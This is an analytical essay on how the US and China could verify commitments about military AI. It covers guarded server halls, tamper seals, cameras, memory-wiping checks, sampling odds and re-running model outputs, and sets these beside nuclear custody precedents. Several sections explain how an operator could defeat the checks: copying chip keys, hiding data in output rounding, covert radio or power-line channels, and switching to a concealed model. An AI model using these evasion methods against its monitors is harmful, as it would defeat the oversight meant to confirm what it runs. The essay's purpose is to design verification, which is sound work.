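The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI safety, but not custody of the machine. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the new discussion one of the most important results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. After the two met again in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the two sides would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

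An incident channel would let A explain a strange event, but B would have to take A's word for it. Custody would require much more openness, and Trump showed little interest in that in September. CBS News quoted him saying that the United States was well ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up".

The White House had promised another exchange on AI by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the next meeting between Trump and Xi. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the main news about military AI came the next day from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

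The two governments have described the outcome differently. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry used similar language and did not mention specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Bessent's version would extend that principle to a much wider range of operations.

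Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. A's escalation adviser would probably comply either way, because officers give the orders, so the understanding wouldn't require A to disclose the adviser, let alone put it under guard. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The more they did, the more B would gain from knowing which machine was making the recommendations.

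Researchers are working on how to do the monitoring, which the governments have left open. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), on how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. It covers verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and guarded hardware would fit best under the last. Its stated goal is shared commitments on AI safety and cross-border risks, a less sensitive starting point than military command. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with officials.

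US export policy may also get in the way of a neutral centre. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. If China ran its adviser on advanced American chips in a third country, it would rely on much the same remote access. Washington would have to make an exception for the centre, or China would have to bring its own chips and persuade the United States to accept them.

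## How would seals, cameras and inspectors show that the machine is unchanged?

Wherever the hall is, B's inspectors can examine A's racks thoroughly only while the racks are out of service. Once the adviser is running, B has to rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has changed or swapped the hardware since it was inspected. Seals, cameras and guards can provide that record but cannot show what the chips are computing, so B would also want to re-run some of the adviser's work on another machine and compare the answers.

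Suppose A and B jointly guard a hall on A's territory, and each of A's 100 racks holds 50 AI chips. The example below follows one of these racks, rack 37, through the procedure.

### From delivery to the first seal

Before delivery, A gives B a list of everything in the rack. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests modelling such lists on the inventories that nuclear facilities send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A nuclear inventory gives the type, quantity, form and location of the material, and any changes since the last report. A data centre's inventory would cover chips, processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility as low for now, because no international body can compel companies to hand over such lists. A and B could avoid that problem by requiring the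 list in their own agreement.

A then delivers 110 racks, ten more than it needs, and B draws ten to take apart. To keep the draw fair, each side writes down a secret number, both reveal their numbers at once, and the sum decides which rack is drawn next. If A has altered five of the 110 racks, B has about a 38% chance of drawing at least one of them. A might be tempted to take that risk, but it can't keep the altered racks out of the draw, and it would be risking the whole agreement. In this example, rack 37 is not among the ten B draws, so it goes forward.

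Engineers from both sides would check each rack of equipment against a list. Harack and colleagues point out that states already have well-established methods for confirming that a building matches its plans and that the equipment inside is what the owner claims. It is harder to confirm that nothing else is there, because electronics keep shrinking. The engineers would have to look for hidden parts, such as a transmitter or a spare storage chip inside a power supply. They would also have to keep new hardware out after the inspection, including anything a small drone could carry in.

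Next, the engineers need to know that the rack's memory is empty. Cankaya describes a way to check this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The engineers must first unplug the rack from its neighbours, which could otherwise store data for it. They then fill its memory with random data and ask for randomly chosen pieces. If the rack returns every piece quickly and correctly, it has no room left for a hidden second model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of chips and hours for the drives. Engineers have only begun to test the method, and it is unclear what someone cheating could do with storage that nobody can fully erase.

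Technicians then load the weights while both teams watch. Each team computes the hash of the loaded file on its own computer and compares it with the hash of the model that A disclosed. If the hashes match, the teams close the rack and fix tamper-indicating seals to its panels and cable connections. The seals show afterwards if someone has opened the rack, but they don't keep anyone out.

Cameras and other sensors monitor the machine between visits. Harack and colleagues suggest overlapping ordinary and infrared cameras, sound detectors, radar and accelerometers. These could detect someone pulling out a circuit board, but not what the chips are calculating. The chips could also respond to random challenges from B every few seconds, so that A could not take one away for an hour without leaving a gap in the responses. This works only if A has not copied the chips' secret keys. The TEE.fail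 attack showed that such keys can be copied with cheap equipment, so the inspectors would have to watch the chips from the day they arrive.

### Why nobody may be alone with the rack

The inspection shows the condition of rack 37 only at the moment the teams finish. If they finish at noon and A's technicians then have the hall to themselves until one o'clock, the technicians could swap a circuit board and fit a copy of the seal. B could find out only by inspecting again and, as with the hidden container, an inspection by B alone would only shift the suspicion to B.

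The guards therefore have to escort everyone, including cleaners and electricians. But nobody would make a fire crew wait for an escort, so after a fire B would have to treat every rack the crew could have reached as uninspected, unless the cameras had kept working through the smoke.

Cankaya proposes that guards and sensors constantly monitor who enters and leaves, which devices they touch, the outer perimeter, the cables of the monitoring equipment, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. Inspectors would make random checks of the seals, the sensors and the devices' origins. Neither side would trust a chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it.

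### How hard is it to defeat every layer?

Harack and colleagues consider tamper evidence simple in theory but very difficult against a state that will spend heavily to defeat it. Cankaya calls seals and cameras a helpful layer of defence, but doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that unguarded hardware has not been tampered with. A could buy the same racks, seals and cameras, build a copy of the hall, and practise there until an attack worked reliably.

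B's best response is to combine several methods. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) review ten ways to check such agreements, including data-centre inspections, and conclude that none is foolproof but that the strengths of some can cover the weaknesses of others. Suppose a search at the door catches a smuggled part 60% of the time, the cameras catch the swap 80% of the time, and the seal check catches it 70% of the time. If the three are independent, A escapes all of them with probability 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 2%. But if A bribes a guard who controls both the door and the cameras, only the seal check can still catch A, and A's chance of escape rises to 30%. Each side therefore has good reason to run its own cameras and search everyone separately.

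B doesn't need perfect detection if A wants to keep its cheating secret. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If A expects to gain 10 points from a swap and would lose 40 if caught, any chance of detection above 25% is enough to deter it. Unlike an attacker who doesn't mind being seen, a secretive one can't keep trying until it succeeds, because it has to escape detection every time.

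The rule is less reassuring than it seems for a military adviser. If A plans to attack in the morning, exposure may do it almost no harm, so even a high chance of detection won't deter it. B then needs an alarm before A can use the altered machine. A camera feed or a missed response from a chip could warn B within seconds, but a broken seal would be useless if an inspector didn't find it until the next month.

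### How many racks to open

Seals and cameras can cover every rack, but opening a rack to compare its parts with the list takes it out of service, so B might open only a sample. Suppose A has altered r of N racks and B opens n at random, and assume that B recognises any alteration in a rack it opens. B's chance of finding at least one altered rack is

P = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n racks from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every altered rack. With 100 racks, five altered and 20 opened, B misses only if all five are among the 80 it leaves shut. The chance of that is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 0.32, so B finds one with probability 0.68.

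| Racks altered, out of 100 | B opens 20 | B opens 45 | B opens 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | over 0.99 | 1 |

As with the chips, sampling works badly if A needs to alter only one rack. One is enough if a single rack can answer questions by itself, because A could put a different model on that rack and send it the one question that matters. If the model is so large that its weights are spread over all the racks, A would have to change many of them to replace it.

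Repeated inspections would be slow to find a single altered rack. If B opened 20 of the 100 racks every month, choosing afresh each time, B would need 14 months to have a 95% chance of opening the altered one. B could open all 100 in five months by working through them in turn, but A could then safely alter a rack just after its turn. If one altered rack is enough for A's purposes, B has to keep every rack under seal and on camera. Random openings would still help test the seals and cameras, since finding an altered part behind an intact seal would show that the seals had failed.

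### Replacing a broken chip

Each repair requires someone to break the seals. If 5% of its 5,000 chips failed each year, A would replace about 250, or roughly one every working day. Harack and colleagues say that a dead chip could perhaps stay in place if the hardware can prove that the chip is off. Otherwise, they would have one of the verifier's inspectors watch the replacement. They call for research on how much this would slow down a data centre.

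If a chip in a rack fails, technicians could leave it until Friday and handle the week's failures together, so that B's inspectors would not have to attend every day. Both teams would check the seal before cutting it, watch the technician fit a spare from a store that both sides guard, clear the memory, reload the weights and compare the hash again. Then they would fit a new seal and record its number. The failed chip would stay in the hall, where A could be sure that nobody was searching it for traces of A's reports.

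Both sides could also keep a running count of the chips, as the IAEA does when it compares the nuclear material a state has declared with what inspectors measure. If A started with 5,000 installed chips and 500 spares, then after 250 repairs the hall should hold 5,000 installed chips, 250 spares and 250 failed ones. A missing chip might be in a laboratory where A is learning to copy its key, and an extra one might be an unrecorded replacement.

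Larger upgrades would be harder to fit into this routine. If A replaced all its racks with a newer design every two or three years, the teams would have to start again from delivery and learn what the new parts should look like.

### Inspectors or cameras?

Past treaties offer some guidance on dividing the work between people and equipment. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often as two-state treaties did. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

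The two-state approach could require many people. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States kept a team of 30 inspectors living beside the Russian missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Their task suited human observers, because a missile is large and has to leave through a gate.

Nuclear inspectors have far more sites to cover. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two per location. By 30 June 2025, it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how the agency uses seals, always-on cameras and data transmission to monitor declared facilities continuously.

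A and B would probably use their own inspectors, as pairs of states usually have. But a rack can change much faster than a missile factory, so they would also need the continuous monitoring that institutions tend to use. With only one or two halls to watch, they could do both. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states gave them access. The main aim of these measures is to make sure that declared chips stay where they are, which is easier to check than whether anyone has altered them.

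The Uppsala figures don't show how well any of this would work. They come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and describe what treaties provided for, not how often inspectors caught violations. Chips also differ from nuclear material in that B could find all 5,000 in place and still not know what they were running, while an IAEA inspector who finds all the declared plutonium in place has learned most of what matters.

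### Checking the answers

Even a perfect physical record would show only that the racks are the ones B inspected, and B could not fully examine their chips. To check the calculations, B can rely on the boundary device's fingerprints, and checkers can ask A for some of the original records and re-run them on a second machine.

Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult, because both states have to trust the machines that do the re-running. Cankaya proposes running each check side by side on at least three small clusters of computers, so that no single machine needs the trust of both states. A would trust one cluster, B another and a third party the third. The clusters would use different hardware and software so that one flaw could not affect them all, and no result would leave the room unless all their results matched. Cankaya would put them inside the operator's data centre, where they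 might fill only three racks.

B's cluster would still need fast AI chips, and B may not trust those either. Cankaya suggests giving the chips the question but not the answer that A recorded, so that a rigged chip has to do the calculation and can't just repeat A's answer. A much simpler device, which B can trust, then compares the two answers.

The record must also be complete. In Cankaya's design, B supplies the recording device and A receives a copy of everything it sends out. A recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that the device sends nothing else. An optical splitter does the copying. In its simplest form it is two glass fibres fused together, so an inspector with a microscope can check it for tampering. If A disabled the device, B would notice that the fingerprints had stopped. To hide this, A would have to forge fingerprints that still matched when B asked for the originals.

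A might instead try to get data past the recorder by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders are much more likely to limit such hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second than to eliminate them. That limit would stop A from bringing in a new model, because a model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take about 200 years to send at that speed. However, an order to switch to a model already hidden in the rack could arrive in under a second, so clearing the memory before the first seal is essential.

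Re-running a small sample of a large commercial service's requests can limit how much cheating is possible. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 GPUs handling about 17 billion requests a day. If inspectors re-ran about 11,000 of them at random, roughly one in 1.6 million, and found no problem, they could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. The confidence depends on how many requests they check, not on the size of the service.

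A's adviser needs a stricter test, because a single answer could start a war. Suppose officers consult it 30 times a week, or 1,560 times a year, and one of those answers comes from another model. If B checked 300 of the answers, it would have only a 19% chance of finding it. Re-running all 1,560 would be better, and a few racks could easily do this because each check takes about as much computing as the original answer.

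### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running an answer works best if the model always gives exactly the same result, but AI chips can round differently depending on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. In a language model, a small rounding difference can occasionally change which word comes next, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

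B could allow for small differences, but a cheat could exploit this tolerance. Harack and colleagues warn that an operator might hide data in the last digits of its outputs, where a checker would dismiss it as noise. A slightly altered model might also pass the check.

Researchers have made progress on this since early 2025. Cankaya describes Verde, a system that fixes the order of the additions and gets identical results on different Nvidia GPUs. DiFR, also from 2025, allows for differing results and uses statistics to test whether the claimed model produced an answer. It can detect, for example, whether the operator has stored the weights at lower precision than claimed. Another team that year calculated how much hidden information the remaining differences could carry, and reduced that limit by orders of magnitude.

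In 2026 Cankaya proposed a way to reproduce the original rounding exactly without slowing the adviser. A would record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. A checker with this information can imitate the original additions in the same order, even on a different kind of chip.

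This would let A keep the model its officers have tested, whereas the Sable proof system needs a whole-number version that sometimes gives different answers. But Cankaya demonstrated the method on a model with only 4 billion weights and did not try to make the checking software fast. The wider design is a working draft for MIRI, and Cankaya asks other specialists to point out its mistakes. A's adviser might be a hundred times larger, but A would use it lightly, which would help. If A always ran one question at a time, the batch size would never change, and A could also accept slower software that fixes the order of the additions.

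### When an alarm goes off

A failed check doesn't show who or what caused the failure. If A cannot produce a record that matches its fingerprint, Cankaya would count that as a failure by A. If the record matches but the re-run gives a different answer, A may have used another model, recorded the wrong settings or had an equipment fault. If the checking clusters give different results, one may be faulty or someone may have tampered with it.

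False alarms could be common. Suppose each of the 100 racks has three seals, and each seal has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of looking broken when nobody has touched it. B would see about 110 false alarms a year, or two a week. The agreement would soon collapse if B treated each one as a violation, but if B got used to ignoring them, A could open a rack and blame a bad seal. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and agreeing on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. He does not say what those investigations should be, since the question is partly political.

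A and B could at least make the first step automatic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. The researchers therefore want technical anomalies to trigger inspections without a formal accusation. B might also hesitate because accusing A during a crisis could make it worse. If every broken seal led to a joint inspection within an hour, B would not have to accuse anyone.

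Suppose the seal on rack 37 breaks one night while the cameras are out of order. Both teams could take the rack out of service, compare its parts with the list, clear its memory and reload the weights. B still wouldn't know whether someone had replaced a chip with an altered copy, because checking could require destroying the chip. It would be simpler to retire the rack and install a spare from the guarded store, but A would need enough spares to do this whenever B had a reasonable doubt.

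## Have armed forces accepted outside custody of working military systems before?

Seals, escorts and shared guards would put outsiders between A's officers and a machine they may need in a war. Armed forces have tolerated this several times since 1945, though with bombs, missiles and radar stations rather than AI hardware. Outsiders who only watched usually stayed until the agreement that sent them ended. Those whose cooperation the forces needed before they could fight found it much harder to keep their role, and one agency gradually lost its custody over twenty years.

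### The civilians who kept the bombs

In 1946 Congress gave custody of American nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The fullest account of what followed is the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study released with many numbers and place names blacked out. The department was a party to the dispute over custody, so its judgments call for some caution, though the study also includes the commission's arguments.

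In April 1947 the stockpile was still only about 13 unassembled bombs, which nobody could have used quickly. The military wanted custody of them nonetheless. That November General Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the armed forces with the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the forces could be ready at all times only if they held the bombs themselves. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, answered that the forces had no experience storing or maintaining them.

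In an argument that eventually prevailed, a 1948 military memorandum held that orders should run in one line from the president to combat units. It warned that a function "controlled by two masters" might fail at the critical moment, through confusion rather than bad faith.

The United States kept its atomic bombs in civilian custody even during the Berlin crisis. When the Soviet Union blockaded the city in June 1948, President Truman sent bombers to Europe but kept the bombs in the United States. His defence secretary asked for custody of them a month later. Truman refused and said publicly that the civil authorities should keep atomic weapons. The civil and military agencies then drew up plans for an emergency handover and rehearsed them.

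Meanwhile, the commission was coming to depend on the military, which it was supposed to keep at a distance. At one storage site, 11 commission employees worked alongside about 500 soldiers, who inspected, maintained and guarded the weapons. Lilienthal's point about inexperience no longer applied by 1950, because the military was already doing the work.

The Korean War brought a compromise between military and civilian custody. A bomb of that period would not produce a nuclear explosion without a capsule of nuclear material, which a crew could insert late. Truman let the military take the rest of the bomb to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, while the civilian commission kept the capsules in the United States, ready to fly out. This saved the forces time and scarce transport aircraft. But in 1951 Truman sent some capsules to Guam as well, and in 1953 President Eisenhower let the military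 have enough capsules for the bomb assemblies at sea and at bases where the United States needed no other government's consent.

In 1955, Eisenhower tried once more to divide custody of nuclear weapons between civilians and the military. Civilians would keep custody of weapons above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, even at bomber bases and on warships. Atomic Energy Commission employees were stationed with the crews, and nobody could insert a nuclear capsule unless a custodian approved and was present.

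The military's complaints about this arrangement were practical, and A's officers would recognise most of them. If a base commander loaded his bombers before the president had released the weapons, his crews had to unload them again to put the capsules in. An aircraft that fled a threatened base without its capsule had to land before it could attack. A civilian's presence aboard a warship might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying, however good his cover story. The custodians also relied heavily on the military's communications to learn of a release order. A practice alert in June 1955, shortly before the civilians moved in, had shown potentially serious delays in authorising a handover and telling people about it.

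Two changes in 1956 removed most of the remaining outside custody. In April, Eisenhower approved automatic transfer, under which the custodians would hand over every finished weapon as soon as one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, without waiting for the president to approve that particular transfer. In June the commission agreed to take its civilians off the ships and let officers act as its custodians, and in 1957 it extended this to the bases. The commander who would use the weapons now also guarded them on the commission's behalf. In 1959 Eisenhower transferred all the weapons at bases and on ships to the military, which then held about 82% of the stockpile.

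From March 1960, the rules for releasing the weapons the commission still held were stricter. A commander's declaration was no longer enough, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them had to give the order. By then this made little difference to the military. According to a paper sent to the White House in 1961 with Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, less than 10% of the stockpile would be left in the commission's control.

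The commission gave up its last weapons voluntarily. In 1966 it was due to keep about 1,800, roughly 6% of the total, and its chairman proposed handing them over to save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967. The US Department of Defense attributes the commission's gradual loss of custody partly to shorter decision times, which fell "from hours to minutes" once warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines. That explanation fits the weapons on alert, but the last 1,800 were a reserve in storage depots, and the commission gave them up because guarding them no longer achieved anything.

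### American warheads on allied aircraft

The United States then became the outside custodian for other countries' forces. In December 1957 it offered its NATO allies nuclear warheads for their own aircraft and missiles, on condition that Americans kept custody of the warheads until war broke out. Custody meant that Americans controlled access so closely that an ally would have to use force to get a weapon without permission.

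How much of a weapon the Americans kept in their own hands depended on how quickly it had to fire. For short-range missiles and artillery, for which they expected hours of warning, they kept the warheads in a store, and even after fitting a warhead they held back its capsule or arming plug. Nike Hercules, an air-defence missile, needed some warheads in place at all times, so the Americans kept the arming plugs and motor igniters and controlled the firing console. Jupiter, a missile that could reach the Soviet Union, stood upright with its warhead attached and could be launched within fifteen minutes. Removing a part would have made it too slow, so the Americans held one launch key and an allied officer held another.

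Two allied strike aircraft in each squadron also went on fifteen-minute alert with complete weapons aboard. NATO's supreme commander, an American general, made that decision in January 1960, and it took effect in July. Congress had passed the law on custody, but its committee on nuclear matters learned of the change only afterwards. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, classes where to put a weapon and how alert to keep it as operational decisions, but in this case the decision also determined who could take the bomb.

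Late in 1960, members of that committee, led by Congressman Chet Holifield, visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In his letter to President Kennedy, Holifield called the custody system "fictional" and warned of accidents and unauthorised use (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). In the full report, the members doubted that the alert arrangements were legal and recommended better protection against rifle fire and against anyone secretly x-raying a weapon to learn its design.

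A second survey, in April 1962, shows that the Americans still did little of the guarding. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962) is a State Department observer's account of ten sites. At the air force sites, allied troops controlled the gates, patrolled the fences and dealt with intruders, while the American custodians carried pistols only for their own protection. The rule that nobody should be alone with a nuclear weapon was followed, but allied soldiers helped enforce it on the Americans.

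At a Jupiter site, one American usually walked around three missiles while an American officer sat in the launch van wearing the keys. The officer could refuse to turn a key, but a determined crew could have removed him and, given time, reached the wiring behind the lock. The Americans could not reach the warheads unless allied technicians lowered the missiles, and removing all the warheads would have taken 45 hours. The quickest ways to prevent a launch were to shoot a hole in the missile or throw a grenade into the van, but neither would have stopped unauthorized people from taking the warhead. The observer called American custody of these warheads "essentially symbolic" and thought it prudent to assume that a commander in a crisis would use everything within reach.

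These were allies, and none is known to have seized a warhead. The survey was about what they could have done. B would ask the same about A's guards, with far more suspicion.

### A code instead of a guard

The United States addressed this problem with a lock. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, two of its consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, began looking into one in 1960. Their device, which became known as the permissive action link, was a coded switch inside the weapon that blocked the circuits needed to arm it. In an early version, two custodians connected a decoder by cable and entered a four-digit code that neither knew in full. An ally could then have the bomb on its aircraft without being able to set it off.

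Kennedy stopped sending further weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, officials wanted the locks in case an ally seized a weapon or a disturbed individual tried to fire one. In June 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying them for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those assigned to American units (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). Fitting them took longer, and a 1965 order still called for the locks as soon as practicable, starting with the weapons on fifteen-minute alert.

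The lock separated holding a weapon from being able to use it, which custody had always combined. The holder could now be close to the aircraft while the person with the authority was far away, because a code could be sent by radio, whereas a capsule had to be flown in. That eased the conflict at the centre of all these disputes, which is that a nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. The US Department of Defense concedes that the need for quick reaction is "not by any means compatible" with the need for protection against accidental or mistaken launch.

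This example uses invented figures to show the conflict and how far extra keyholders can ease it. Suppose each keyholder has a 2% chance of failing to answer in time and a 1% chance of being bribed, tricked or overpowered by someone without authority, and that keyholders fail independently.

| Keys needed | Blocked when properly ordered, per 10,000 | Open to misuse, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 200 | 100 |
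| Both of two | 396 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 12 | 3 |

Adding a second compulsory key makes misuse a hundred times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of a blocked order. Requiring any two keys out of three makes both less likely than with a single key. This advantage depends on the keyholders failing independently, which is unlikely in war because one attack on a communications centre could silence all three.

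### Watchers in the desert and at the factory gate

Egypt and Israel accepted outsiders at working military installations in 1976, three years after fighting a war. Under their agreement of September 1975, each side ran one surveillance station near the mountain passes of western Sinai to warn it of an attack. American civilians from the Sinai Field Mission watched both stations. They checked who and what went in and out, confirmed that the stations were used only for surveillance, and ran some smaller watch posts.

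A few minutes' warning could have mattered a great deal to either army. But the Egyptians and Israelis operated their own equipment, and their warnings did not pass through the Americans, so both stations would have kept working without them. No war tested the arrangement. The mission continued after Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, while Israel withdrew from the peninsula in stages, and closed in 1982, when a multinational force took over.

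The United States and the Soviet Union used no third party when they posted inspectors at each other's missile factories under the 1987 INF Treaty. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, a town west of the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. Neither team took custody of any missiles. A delay at the factory gate was inconvenient but didn't affect missiles already in service, so neither side gave up any readiness. The inspections ran for the full term the treaty allowed, continuing after the Soviet Union dissolved.

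They also prepared the way for more. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. He finds no known major failure in the strongest of these bilateral systems. That is a good record, though it would not include violations nobody discovered. The inspectors mostly made simple measurements, such as the length of a missile, which give the same result whoever takes them, but B would have no such easy test for a rack of chips.

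Baker is hopeful about AI because states accepted inspectors close to their secrets and even told each other where their nuclear bases were. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems of inspecting AI hardware could become no worse than ones states have already managed. However, he is writing about training large models on thousands of specialised chips, and he expects states to be less willing to pay for verification in AI because they currently give its risks a lower priority. For A's adviser, the financial cost would be small, but A would have to accept a possible delay in a crisis, which the missile inspections never required.

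### The warning centre that never opened

As 2000 approached, officials in Washington and Moscow worried that old computers would misread the date and blank a warning screen or show a false attack. So Russian officers spent the turn of the year at an air force base in Colorado, sitting beside Americans and looking at information from the American missile-warning system. If something odd appeared on a screen in Moscow, the Russian officers could ask the Americans about it and telephone home.

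The arrangement was modest and lasted only a few weeks. The Americans chose what to show, and both countries kept full control of their own warning systems. It went well enough that Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to set up a permanent version in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center. The centre never opened. Disagreements over taxes and legal liability delayed it, and relations between the two countries then worsened.

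A passive, peacetime arrangement that slowed nobody down still failed. The temporary centre had a deadline that neither government could move. After that deadline passed, officials could argue indefinitely about who would pay the tax on imported equipment.

### Was it the minutes?

A simple reading of these cases is that outside custody lasts only when a system does not have to be used within minutes. The NATO warheads are the best evidence for this, and the other cases fit less well. The custodian, the law and the alliance stayed the same for all the NATO weapons, but the Americans held less of a weapon the faster it had to fire.

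| What outsiders held or watched | Relationship | Time the forces had | Could the outsiders block use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs, 1947–67 | Two agencies of one state | Hours, later minutes | Yes, until the rules changed | The military took over in stages |
| Warheads for NATO forces | Allies | Fifteen minutes for the fastest | In law yes, in practice often not | Coded locks backed up the guards |
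| Sinai surveillance stations | Rivals, with a third party | Minutes | No | Lasted until after the peace treaty |
| Missile factory gates | Rivals | Days or longer | No | Ran its full term |
| Shared missile warnings | Rivals | Minutes | No | Worked briefly, then never reopened |

The Sinai stations' work was as urgent as that of a bomber on alert, but the outside monitors stayed because the stations could operate without waiting for them. The military did have to wait for the civilian commission to hand over the bombs. The need for speed made that delay more serious, but the military had already objected to it in 1947, when the bombs were still stored unassembled. An outsider's chances of being accepted therefore seem to depend on whether the system can work without the outsider's help, with time pressure mattering mainly when it can't.

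The fourth column is the most discouraging for a neutral data centre. No outsider could stop a military system from working in any of the three arrangements between rivals. The outsiders who had that power were a state's own civilians and an ally, and even they had trouble keeping it. The United States could insist on its locks because it owned the warheads, and most of the allies had no others. B would have no such leverage over A, which can buy or build its own computers.

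Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since governments that refuse custody leave less of a record than those that accept it. None of the three arrangements between rivals had to withstand a war between those rivals. But the cases support some of the designs described earlier more than others. Stationing inspectors at A's site, or using a device that records traffic without delaying it, would resemble the arrangements in the Sinai and at Votkinsk. Running the adviser in a hall that B or the host can switch off would resemble civilian custody of the bombs, except that the custodians would be foreign, and half would work for A's enemy.

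### How a computer differs from a bomb or a radar

Because a bomb goes unused in peacetime, the commission could keep a capsule for years without hindering the military, and faults in the handover appeared only during drills. A's officers consult their adviser 30 times a week, so a custodian who got in the way would frustrate them within days. This makes custody of the adviser more of a burden in peacetime, but it also means that both sides would find the faults early and could fix them before a crisis.

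Bombs also differ from models in that they cannot be copied. While the commission held every capsule in the country, the military could not have secretly kept another. A could keep a spare copy of its model, so it would still have its adviser if it lost the guarded hall. But the spare also weakens any lock. A coded switch on the guarded racks would work like a permissive action link only if A could not run the same file somewhere else, and A almost certainly could.

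An observer outside a radar station can see much of what goes on there. The Americans in Sinai could tell from the people and vehicles that a surveillance station had not become a base for an attack. B's watchers would learn far less from the door of a server hall, so they would also need the fingerprints and repeated calculations.

The most important difference to A's generals would be that they can fight without the adviser. The American military's strongest argument in 1948 against outside custody of its bombs was that a custodian's mistake might leave it with no weapon. If a custodian blocked A's adviser, A would lose some advice, and its officers would make decisions as they did before they had it. A military might well accept an outside veto over advice, even if it would never accept one over its bombs. But the easier it is for A to manage without the guarded machine, the less B learns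 from guarding it.

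## Would a hosted machine answer fast enough?

A's officers will consult a guarded machine only if its answers arrive in time to be useful. The question and answer take time to travel, the model takes time to run, and the custodian may take time to check the answer before releasing it. Distance affects only the travel time. A hall on A's own territory or the sealed container could be close to the officers, but a neutral data centre would probably be in another country.

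### How long the signal takes

Light travels about 200 km through glass fibre in a millisecond (ms), so every 1,000 km between the officers and the machine adds 10 ms to the round trip. If the centre were in Geneva, the round trip would take at least 65 ms from Washington, about 6,500 km away, and at least 82 ms from Beijing, about 8,200 km away.

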